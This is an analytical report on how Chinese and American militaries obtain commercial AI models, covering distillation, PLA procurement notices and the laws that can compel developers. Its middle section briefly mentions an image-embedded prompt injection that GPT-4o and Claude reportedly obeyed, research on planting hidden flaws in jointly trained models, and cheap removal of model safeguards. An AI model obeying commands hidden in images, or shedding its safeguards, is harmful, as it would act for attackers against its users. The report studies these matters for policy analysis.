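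The two researchers, at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, showed this with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind early versions of ChatGPT. They asked it for one-sentence descriptions of 2.15 million pieces of code and trained several student models on them. The student they recommended had 350 million weights and could run on a single graphics card. In a blind comparison, programmers preferred GPT-3.5's descriptions 52 percent of the time and the student's 46 percent, and rated the two about equally accurate.

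Distillation can also transfer a teacher model's way of working through a problem if engineers collect its intermediate steps as well as its conclusions. A Chinese civilian project did something similar on a small scale in 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning. They translated the answers to make 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to further train an Alibaba model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they pay for one expensive query and can reuse the answer many times.

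### The papers that Reuters and Jamestown reviewed

AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reported that researchers linked to the PLA used distillation widely. The article carried the results of a July 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters checked them and found about two dozen further cases with military links.

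Some of the papers name the American model used to generate their training data. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for training a text classifier. They proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content. Haiku was the smallest model in its generation, and classifying text does not require a frontier model.

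In *基于思维链的大语言模型知识蒸馏*, Li, Pu and colleagues tried to train a small model to reproduce a large model's reasoning. Four of the five researchers worked at Xidian University and one at a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They collected the large model's worked solutions, generating eight responses to each question and correcting the weaker ones by hand, then fine-tuned the small model on the result. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, identifies the large model as OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

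In other cases, researchers used distillation to fit models onto military hardware. A team at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and support targeting decisions after losing contact with its base. A group at the Academy of Military Science ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. These are the most clearly military tasks in AsiaOne's account, but AsiaOne does not name an American teacher model for either. Because a military can also distil its own models, the 80 documents cannot all be counted as cases of copying from the United States.

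### The paper from Unit 96941

According to AsiaOne, researchers at PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing used GPT-3.5 "to process sensitive military source code", and then trained a model that could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters, whose review included this claim, described 96941 as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thought it might belong to the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles.

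*Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains in its abstract that programmers who use ChatGPT must send their code to an untrusted third party, which many organisations cannot accept. The researchers instead trained an open model on sample outputs from GPT-3.5. The abstract does not mention military code, and sending such code to OpenAI would have defeated the purpose of keeping it from third parties.

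It also follows the abstract of Su and McMillan's 2023 paper almost sentence by sentence. Both describe the same task, the same teacher model and a student model with 350 million weights. Cheung quotes the PLA paper as finding no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision, which matches the American result. Su and McMillan had published GPT-3.5's answers as a dataset that anyone could download. The PLA researchers may therefore have repeated the American experiment with that dataset, without sending OpenAI any requests.

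The paper still shows that a military unit wanted a private tool for explaining code and knew how to get one, but it is weak evidence that the PLA extracted anything new from OpenAI.

Some of Cheung's other examples also fit his argument only loosely. One paper that he cites as an attempt to conceal a model's origins is, judging by its title, about planting hidden flaws in a model that several parties train together. In another study, researchers attacked models rather than copying them. They hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly obeyed the commands. Researchers at the PLA's Cyberspace Force and Information Engineering University wrote a paper that fits better. By Cheung's account, they studied how to remove a teacher model's hidden markings from a student model while keeping the skills the student had learned. Several of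 Cheung's endnotes also appear to list the wrong papers.

### The developers, Washington and Beijing

Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China or to companies that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the safeguards of the original. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters about the military papers.

Both companies had already complained about distillation by Chinese AI companies. According to Fox News, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had disguised their connections to get around OpenAI's geographic restrictions. Anthropic alleged that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fake accounts. The two companies and Google have since begun to coordinate against unauthorised distillation through an industry body, according to a Fudan University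 analysis, which attributes the campaign to American unease about China's progress.

A developer has a better chance of stopping distillation than of controlling downloaded weights, because the teacher model runs on the developer's own computers. But a request made for distillation can look like any other request. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading American companies had seen "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse of their models, and that they had to balance prevention against easy access for ordinary customers. A military team that needs only a few thousand answers would probably be harder to notice than a company collecting millions.

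The companies' terms are also poorly suited to military cases. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule, but a PLA tool that describes code for the PLA's own programmers barely competes with ChatGPT. OpenAI's rule requiring approval for national-security uses is more relevant, but the company introduced it only in October 2025, after some of these papers had appeared.

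Beijing rejects the accusations, arguing that American companies use similar methods, and has accused Washington of "hegemonism" in AI. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique, an American official told Reuters. The Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. Neither the PLA nor China's foreign ministry responded to Reuters about the military research.

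Beijing is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. American companies and universities use it too, and AsiaOne notes that it is not illegal. The dispute is about taking a model's outputs in breach of the developer's terms. Cheung cites a Chinese legal scholar who thought those terms practically unenforceable, because copyright protects how something is expressed, not the capabilities that distillation copies. The scholar proposed a law that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies objected.

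Just Security makes a separate argument for American government action, based on national security. It warns that capabilities Chinese companies extract from American models could reach the PLA through military-civil fusion, even if no PLA laboratory contacts an American developer.

### A whole model or a few copied skills

A military user can do much more with a downloaded model. It already has general abilities such as translation, programming and summarising, and the user can alter any part of it. But the user gets only what a company has chosen to release, which may be well behind the best closed models.

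Distillation lets engineers train their own model on a better model's answers, but it transfers only the skills they think to ask about. They need access to the better model while they collect its answers, often through an intermediary, and need it again if they want to benefit from a newer version. Their model also inherits the better model's mistakes, but it can be small enough to run on a drone or a ship.

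Both routes weaken safeguards. A downloaded model comes with refusals that the user has to train away. A student model may never learn to refuse, because its training data includes no refusals.

The methods are often combined, because an open-weight model is the natural starting point for the student model. A military laboratory could take a Chinese open-weight model, add selected skills from a closed American one, and run the result on its own network.

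### How much the papers prove

Sceptics argue that academic papers exaggerate what an army can do, because researchers choose the test, the comparison and the examples, and have careers and funding to consider. ChatBIT outperformed a weak model on a poor measure of accuracy, and the jamming experiment took place in a simulation. None of the papers described here reports a unit relying on an American-derived model in an operation.

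Cheung replies that the papers show the minimum the PLA is capable of, "not a ceiling". Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, so papers published from 2024 to 2026 describe work with models from 2023 and 2024. Researchers also have reason to hide their best results, especially if they broke a foreign company's rules to get them.

Both arguments have merit, since a paper can exaggerate the model it describes while the PLA keeps better ones secret. But secrecy is not evidence that better models exist. The papers are good evidence that military researchers wanted American models and could obtain some of them or their outputs, but much weaker evidence of useful military capability. Cheung himself does not consider distillation decisive.

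It is also unclear how much the PLA still needs American models. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in November 2024 that ChatBIT's base model was not particularly powerful and that DeepSeek's latest model already rivalled a much larger version of Llama. It expected the American lead to grow as restrictions on chip exports took effect. By July 2026, American officials were complaining that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, which they blamed mainly on distillation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that better engineering, data and model design had also contributed.

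Some American influence may reach the PLA through those Chinese models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* notes reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories distilled American systems. In one experiment by Chinese researchers, Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and a DeepSeek model named OpenAI as its creator. This suggests distillation, although a model could also pick up such statements from chatbot conversations posted online. Whatever the models' origins, no American developer can cut off the PLA's access to them, and the PLA has little reason to build on an old version of Llama while they are available.

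## PLA purchasing of Chinese open-weight models

The PLA has asked suppliers for systems that run models from at least five Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Zhipu (GLM), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and MiniMax. All five publish the weights of at least some of their models. Most of the evidence comes from PLA purchasing notices, which show what a unit wanted to buy but rarely what it received. The notices reveal very little about whether the developers helped.

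The newest collection of notices is in a joint report that cites several of them, which the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security, released on 20 November 2026. The press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes an inquiry into how American companies had built Chinese open-weight models into their consumer platforms. None of the report's five main findings is about PLA purchasing.

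### Five requests in the House report

IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an article from an Indian news agency, describes five of the notices. The Chinese military was the prospective buyer in each, but the article names no units. All five were requests, so they are not evidence that the military bought or used what it asked for.

In the earliest of the five notices, from October 2024, the PLA sought GLM models to run on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. Zhipu had released the weights of some GLM models at the time and kept others closed, so the buyer may have wanted a version that only Zhipu could supply. That would make this notice unusual among the five.

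In a January 2026 notice, the PLA sought servers on which developers could work with Qwen and DeepSeek for an "intelligent command information system". A command system is closer to military operations than an office network, but the PLA was requesting development equipment, and a commander might never use what the developers build.

IANS gives no year for the remaining three notices, although the order of its account suggests 2026. One, from May, was a request for comments on a planned project. The project called for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models that could run on an internal military network without internet access. The PLA wanted to use them to write software and build AI agents.

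On 2 July the PLA asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to run locally in a medical system. The model would help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions, and a civilian hospital might publish much the same request.

The notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment where staff practise on computer systems. The PLA wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". This could be to prepare for offensive operations, but defenders also need realistic attacks to practise against. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

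Earlier research may have covered the same cyber range. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province requested a range that could work with DeepSeek and other large models, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, which publishes work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The unit's notice contained the same two phrases about attack and penetration. Both notices could belong to one project, or two units could have copied the same specification, so counting them as two ranges is risky.

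### What other researchers found

Reuters and two Washington research groups had already found similar demand, mostly for DeepSeek. Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and only one that referred to Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation study (Cheung and Lau, 2025), found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. Jamestown gave Reuters the study before publication, and the two sets of tenders may overlap, so adding the counts could include some tenders twice.

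The PLA's purchasing platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or more than four million in six months, so even dozens of documents are a tiny share of the total. Cheung and Lau acknowledge that few of the notices concern military AI, but they think the focus on DeepSeek among those few is significant.

The five House notices are not enough to establish that the PLA has broadened its interest since 2025. Three of them name Qwen, but the committees selected all five as examples for a report on another subject.

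The military tasks in CSET's documents are more varied than those in the House notices. The Observatory reports that in August 2025 a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Other requests were for DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles and to be used with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

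In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are subject to US export controls. It planned to use them with models it called DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, for research apparently on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. DeepSeek probably made DeepSeek-70B by training Llama, a model from the US company Meta, on the outputs of its own reasoning model.

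### From requests to use

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET analysts Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had relatively small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The analysts concluded that many were probably trials, and that the PLA may have had low expectations for each one. The requests do not show whether the PLA adopted anything that suppliers proposed.

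The documents would also be hard for outsiders to check because they are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out citations to individual requests because of their sensitivity. They do invite readers to contact them about sources.

The Observatory's article, by two of the same analysts, goes further at one point and describes the PLA as "deploying" leading Chinese models for military purposes. Requests alone do not show deployment, and the article later cautions that public procurement documents do not allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

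There is some evidence that the PLA uses Chinese open-weight models, but much of it comes from organisations that work with the PLA. In February 2025 Norinco, the state-owned arms maker, unveiled the P60, a vehicle that could carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters reported that DeepSeek powered it. The unveiling does not show that the P60 is in service, and China keeps secret how such systems work and how widely it has deployed them.

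Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, and the speed does not show whether the assessments were good.

Cheung and Lau found more direct testimony from a senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute in Shenyang, who had worked on two of the PLA's fighter jets. He said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. Cheung and Lau also report that trials of some systems were under way.

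Military experts in China disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology and elsewhere like that it needs less computing power and can run on Chinese chips. Others worry about unreliable response times, tests with small samples, and tampering with open-source components. Experts at an army academy thought R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, was too large for small unmanned vehicles.

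According to Cheung and Lau, PLA experts see DeepSeek's V3 as a more compact alternative to R1 that sometimes gives dangerous tactical answers, such as assigning targets too aggressively. In fact, V3 is the same size as R1, which DeepSeek built from it. Whether the PLA experts or Cheung and Lau made the error, it is a reason for caution about the technical claims in this literature.

### How to buy a model without its developer

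Suppose a military hospital wants to use DeepSeek to help write medical records, as in the notice of 2 July. It publishes a request, and an IT contractor wins the job. The contractor buys servers, downloads DeepSeek's weights from a public website and carries them on a disk to the hospital's isolated network. Its engineers install software to run the model and connect the model to the records system.

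The contractor might then fine-tune the model on the hospital's old records. The hospital pays the contractor, while DeepSeek receives no money or data and may never learn that the hospital uses its model. A contractor with the weights can also fine-tune models for intelligence tasks, and Recorded Future judged that the PLA and the defence industry were probably giving priority to such models.

A PLA unit could use Qwen with little or no contact with Alibaba, much as American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States for customer support. Both Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or made a commercial agreement with one.

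Chinese state media promote this independence as an advantage. A week after the House report, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) called local use of open-weight models crucial for users with strict privacy requirements, but did not mention armed forces. It also cited a government figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models worldwide, too many for developers to trace.

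Cheung and Lau report that private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT company that is eligible for classified projects and builds its computing systems mainly on Huawei chips. The company's defence contracts were for AI hardware and worth tens of millions of yuan. Much of the money in a "DeepSeek contract" may therefore be spent on hardware.

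Earlier award notices show that procurement records can reveal a developer's connections to the PLA. In McFaul and colleagues' data for 2023 and 2024, iFlytek Digital won 20 AI-related contracts, the most of any company that did not report state ownership. One was for a speech-processing and translation system. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of the AI developer iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among those who ultimately benefited from the new ownership. Unlike a request for a "DeepSeek-based" system, these notices link the PLA to people who run a developer.

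McFaul and colleagues' data end in December 2024, shortly before DeepSeek became widely known, so they cannot show who supplied the DeepSeek systems that the PLA requested in 2025 and 2026.

Probasco and colleagues found that many PLA requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years. An older contractor could meet this requirement and supply a model from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. Requests for DeepSeek's models therefore do not show that some requests lacked the requirement, although Probasco and colleagues inferred this from the company's age. Some requests may still have lacked it.

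### What would show that a developer took part

An award notice, contract or payment record naming the developer or a company it controlled would be much better evidence than a request for its model, as would proof that its engineers had installed or maintained a military system. A joint patent or research paper could show that a developer's staff had worked with a military laboratory, but not that the PLA had bought the result.

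The model itself could also be evidence of the developer's involvement. A PLA unit with an unreleased version, or one made specially for the military, would probably have needed the developer's help. Theft would be the main alternative explanation.

The lack of public evidence does not rule out cooperation between developers and the PLA. The PLA does not publish its classified contracts, and McFaul and colleagues note that a company that wins a public contract may gain access to invitation-only contracts. A developer could also help without a contract. Some Chinese laws can compel companies to assist the state, but the existence of these laws does not prove that the state has used them to obtain a developer's help.

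### DeepSeek and Alibaba

A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The government may have secret evidence, but the statement Reuters quoted gave no example of a contract, a payment or technical help. The tenders Reuters saw are consistent with the accusation, but contractors could also have downloaded the model without DeepSeek's knowledge.

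Moolenaar made a related accusation against Nvidia in a January 2026 letter to the commerce secretary. He wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used, and he cited documents that his committee had obtained from Nvidia (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Even if Nvidia did help DeepSeek, that alone does not show that either company helped the military.

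The purchasing notices are even weaker evidence about Alibaba. One buyer would accept either DeepSeek or Qwen for its medical system, so it probably was not relying on a relationship with either developer. In IANS's account, the only evidence on Moonshot AI and MiniMax is a single request for comments.

DeepSeek, Norinco and China's defence ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions about military use of AI, and Alibaba did not respond to questions about Qwen. Their silence is not evidence either way. China's foreign ministry did, however, respond to American claims that six Chinese companies had distilled US models on an industrial scale, dismissing them in September 2026 as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). That denial concerned how the companies had trained their models and did not address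 who had bought them.

### The visits to Zhipu

The committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

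In American intelligence assessments, "moderate confidence" usually means that information is plausible and credibly sourced but not well corroborated. The committees may have meant the same. The public annex about the visits is less than a page long. The chairmen may know more than they published, since there is also a classified annex and Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they had drawn on classified briefings.

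IANS notes that the committees presented the visits separately from the purchasing records, which is sensible because nothing in its account connects the bureau to the request for GLM on an office network. The visits are still more relevant to possible cooperation than the purchasing notices are. A unit that wanted only Zhipu's public models could have downloaded them, so its people presumably went to the headquarters for something else. They might have wanted technical help or an unreleased model, or come for reasons unrelated to models.

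A cyber unit would have good reason to be interested in Zhipu. According to the joint report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work released so far. But the bureau could use the model without Zhipu's help, and the report estimates that removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

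### The committees' case for restrictions

In December 2025, before their inquiry began, both chairmen joined the Republican chairs of seven other committees in a letter asking for Chinese AI companies to be added to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Republic World (2025) reported that the letter's evidence included PLA requests for DeepSeek-based tools from April to October 2025. Cheung and Lau had already covered the same months and described DeepSeek's spread into policing, which also concerned the lawmakers. The letter probably relied on their study, so it should not count as independent confirmation of their findings.

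Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar described their joint inquiry as an investigation of national-security risks from Chinese models when they opened it in April 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

In the November report, the chairmen called for extending federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek. They wanted federal contractors to avoid Chinese models in their government work, and operators of critical infrastructure to avoid them for high-risk functions. They also proposed a standard that would let buyers identify the underlying model in a product sold under another name.

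In a foreword published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that models would be harder to remove because users can adapt and rename them and build them into other products.

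The chairmen's aims gave them a reason to choose the most worrying notices, but there is little reason to doubt that the notices exist, since CSET and Jamestown found similar ones. CSET's analysts also had policy in mind. They argued that limiting China's access to American computing would slow the PLA's use of AI, in an article the Emerging Technology Observatory published on 20 April 2026, two days before a House committee was due to discuss bills on chip exports.

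Restrictions on American users might reduce American dependence on Chinese models, but they would not stop a PLA unit from downloading Qwen. Chinese developers' decisions about what to publish could affect PLA access more. According to the House foreword, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, a PLA unit that wanted one would normally have to deal with the developer.

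## What the American and Chinese cases share and where they differ

Both armed forces have taken up models that companies built mainly for civilians. The table compares six cases.

| Case | Who started the military use | How the model arrived | Did the developer agree? | Can the developer see or stop the use? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | Anthropic and US agencies, from 2024 | Contracts, largely through partners' platforms | Yes, with two limits | No | Strong: court rulings and facts that neither side disputed |
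| OpenAI, Google and xAI models at the Pentagon | The Pentagon and the companies | Contracts | Yes, but many of the terms are secret | OpenAI says it partly can; unknown for Google and xAI | Good on the 2025 agreements (redacted contract papers), weak on classified use |
| Llama in US agencies | Meta and its partners | Downloaded weights | Yes, by separate permission | No | Fair: Meta's announcement and licences |
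| Llama in Chinese military research | Researchers | Downloaded weights | No | No | Good that the research took place; no evidence of use by a PLA unit |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude in Chinese military research | Researchers | Distillation | No | It can block accounts, but cannot control the finished student model | Fair: papers and patents, some known only from summaries |
| DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models in the PLA | PLA units, as far as the notices show | Probably downloaded weights, through contractors | Unknown | Not if the buyer runs downloaded weights | Good on what units requested, weak on delivery and on the developers' part |

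A developer's consent to military use of its model makes little difference to whether it can monitor that use. Meta approved of Lockheed Martin's use of Llama and objected to its use in ChatBIT, but it can monitor neither. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not monitor how Claude was used either, even though it had negotiated terms. A developer keeps some control only if requests pass through its own computers or through software that reports to it.

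The developer's consent matters more for the help a military gets beyond the model itself. The Pentagon's agreements also provide for forecasts about unreleased models, and xAI offered its engineers. Meta gave the makers of ChatBIT no such help. Nobody outside China knows whether DeepSeek or Zhipu gives it to the PLA, and this is the most important gap in the table.

The Chinese entries on who started the military use are also uncertain, because a purchasing notice would not show whether a developer had approached the PLA first.

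### What a developer could refuse

A company can decline to sell a model to a military, sell it but forbid some uses, or stop supplying a military that already depends on it. Anthropic sold Claude but forbade two uses. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up all these choices for that model. Alibaba could not keep the open-weight versions of Qwen out of a military hospital, but it could still withhold an unreleased model or its engineers' help. A state's power to compel developers therefore matters mainly for closed models, future models and engineers' help.

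### What American law can compel

The broadest American power over an unwilling supplier comes from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two powers in the Act's first part. The government can make a company fill defence orders before all others, and regularly does so, including for software. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. Officials used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but have rarely used it since.

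Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 probably relied on these broader powers. Its legal strength would have depended on exactly what the Pentagon demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the two contractual limits, it could argue it was ordering an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the product and that it sold no version without them. Under the regulations, a company may normally reject an order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not accept its usual terms. The Commerce Department can override either exception. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thought the Act's broad wording arguably favoured the government.

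An order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would be harder to defend. A steel mill ordered to serve a shipyard first still makes the same steel, but a retrained model looks more like a new product. Forcing a company to make one could also violate the First Amendment, although the law on this is unsettled. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of those requests, but the FBI was relying on a law that gave it much less explicit power.

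A company that disobeys an order under the Act risks criminal penalties. Its most likely recourse is to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Anthropic never had to do this because, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week and turned to excluding the company instead.

President Biden had already issued an order under a different part of the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The government has since rescinded that order. The Act was due to expire in September 2026, but Trump invoked it in October to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*), so at least part of it appears to remain in force.

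When the United States is at war or war is imminent, another statute, *10 U.S.C. § 4882*, lets the president order "necessary products or materials" from any person or manufacturing industry that can produce them. The supplier must put that order first. The statute's wording suits factories, and it is uncertain whether a trained model would count as a product or material.

The two procurement laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic let it exclude a supplier but not force one to sell. An excluded supplier can go to court, and under § 4713 it has 60 days from being notified to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic got its § 3252 designation overturned, but its § 4713 exclusion still stands.

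The government also demanded that Anthropic keep working during the transition. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. Neither cited a law requiring this. Anthropic had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the courts did not have to decide whether the company could have stopped immediately.

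### What Chinese law can compel

Critics of Chinese technology companies often cite China's National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets (English translation, *2017 PRC National Intelligence Law*, 2017). Intelligence agencies "may require" the necessary help, according to a summary by China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law. WITA's *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* contrasts the law with China's more defensive Counterespionage Law and notes that the intelligence law repeatedly obliges companies to help with a wide range of intelligence work.

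An agency could use this law to ask a developer for user data or for help with a closed model. But the law covers intelligence work and does not give the PLA a general right to order goods from companies. The phrase "in accordance with the law" may limit what an agency can demand, although Article 7 does not explain how. Article 27 lets organisations report officials who exceed their powers, which is much weaker protection than a right to have a court block a demand. The duty of secrecy would make it risky for a company to object in public, as Anthropic did.

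China's National Defence Mobilisation Law reaches further into the economy, but its strongest powers begin only when the state decides to mobilise. China revised the law in August 2026, with effect from 1 October. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) gives the official definition of mobilisation, which includes converting "economic and social strength into national defense capabilities". The state can mobilise in response to threats that include those to China's "development interests", a very flexible term. Under the full text, published in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), the standing committee of the national legislature decides whether to mobilise. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures before the committee decides,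 reporting to it at the same time.

In peacetime, companies must also complete the preparations that the law assigns to them and answer surveys of the resources that the state could mobilise. Xu Kui of the PLA's National Defence University told 81.cn, the PLA's news site, that the revision had added the legal duty to supply this information. An AI company might have to report how much computing power it has, for example.

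One clause in the April 2026 draft of the revision is more relevant to AI developers than most. Once the state has decided to mobilise, companies that supply "technology, data, software" for military research and production must serve those needs first. The US government has a similar power to give defence orders priority. If a company refuses requisition or military procurement, the Chinese government can order it to comply, then compel it and impose a fine. The draft does not expressly limit the procurement penalty to wartime, but nor does it require companies to bid for military work in peacetime. The legislature changed parts of the draft before adopting the law, so the final duties may differ.

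The draft lets the state requisition civilian facilities, equipment, premises and other goods if its reserves cannot meet the need in time. A data centre clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that model weights count as "goods", although an army that took over the servers might get the weights stored on them. Officials must return what they requisition and compensate the owner for direct losses, and they can be disciplined if they do not. The draft gives the owner no procedure for contesting a requisition in advance.

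The adopted law also provides for expropriation, in which the state takes ownership. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* describes this as an expansion of the original 2010 law. But China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) shows that Article 51 of the National Defence Law already allowed both expropriation and requisition for mobilisation, with compensation. Another article of that law, translated in China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense*, requires enterprises to support and participate in national defence "in accordance with the law".

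China is not publicly known to have used any of these laws to make an AI developer work for the PLA, but it could have done so secretly, especially under the intelligence law.

The state can also influence a company by owning shares in it. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that a body linked to China's internet regulator had taken a 1 percent stake in an Alibaba subsidiary. Zhipu has raised money from funds owned by city governments. A small stake can bring a board seat and early knowledge of a company's plans, but it does not by itself bring the power to order military work. Other owners can formally outvote a small state investor, although few would want to defy one that also regulates them. Neither investment is evidence that the company worked for the PLA.

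### Contracts and commands

Anthropic's case supports the American half of the common claim that the United States contracts with its AI developers while China commands them. The company publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, sued, and won in one of two courts. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Both courts published their reasoning, and the D.C. Circuit also published a dissent.

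No Chinese developer is known to have openly refused the PLA. A developer that did would have little reason to expect the courts to protect it, because the Communist Party directs both the courts and the army.

But when Anthropic refused, the American government threatened to compel the company, then tried to cut it off from every federal agency and military contractor, rather than simply buying from someone else. Other developers could see what might happen if they refused. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, who observed that a potential power can be "sufficient leverage" even if the government doesn't use it. The US president can also use the Defense Production Act in peacetime, while most of China's mobilisation powers require a formal decision to mobilise.

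The PLA also gets much of its AI through ordinary purchasing, which the claim leaves out. Private companies bid on the PLA's published requests and, as McFaul and colleagues found, win many of the contracts. Even the draft mobilisation law calls for using market mechanisms and encouraging companies to take part in military research and production. This competition suggests that the PLA seldom needs to make direct demands of companies, though it does not prove that a company could refuse one.

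Both governments buy much of what they want and keep coercive powers in reserve. They differ most clearly in what a company can do after it refuses a military demand. An American developer can publicise the demand, challenge it before a judge who does not answer to the Pentagon, and keep selling to civilians in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens that protection for companies that depend on military sales, but Chinese developers have nothing comparable.

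### Two unequal records

Much of the best American evidence comes from lawsuits. Anthropic and the Pentagon had to give a court their emails and sworn statements, and each could challenge the other's account. The Intercept obtained the contract documents by suing under a disclosure law. China has no equivalent public record of a dispute between a developer and the PLA.

The American record has its own bias, because lawsuits create public records about the companies that go to court. The public knows far more about Anthropic's limits than about the terms that Google and SpaceX accepted for classified work. Because the best-documented developer is also the one that refused, American developers as a group may look more independent than they are.

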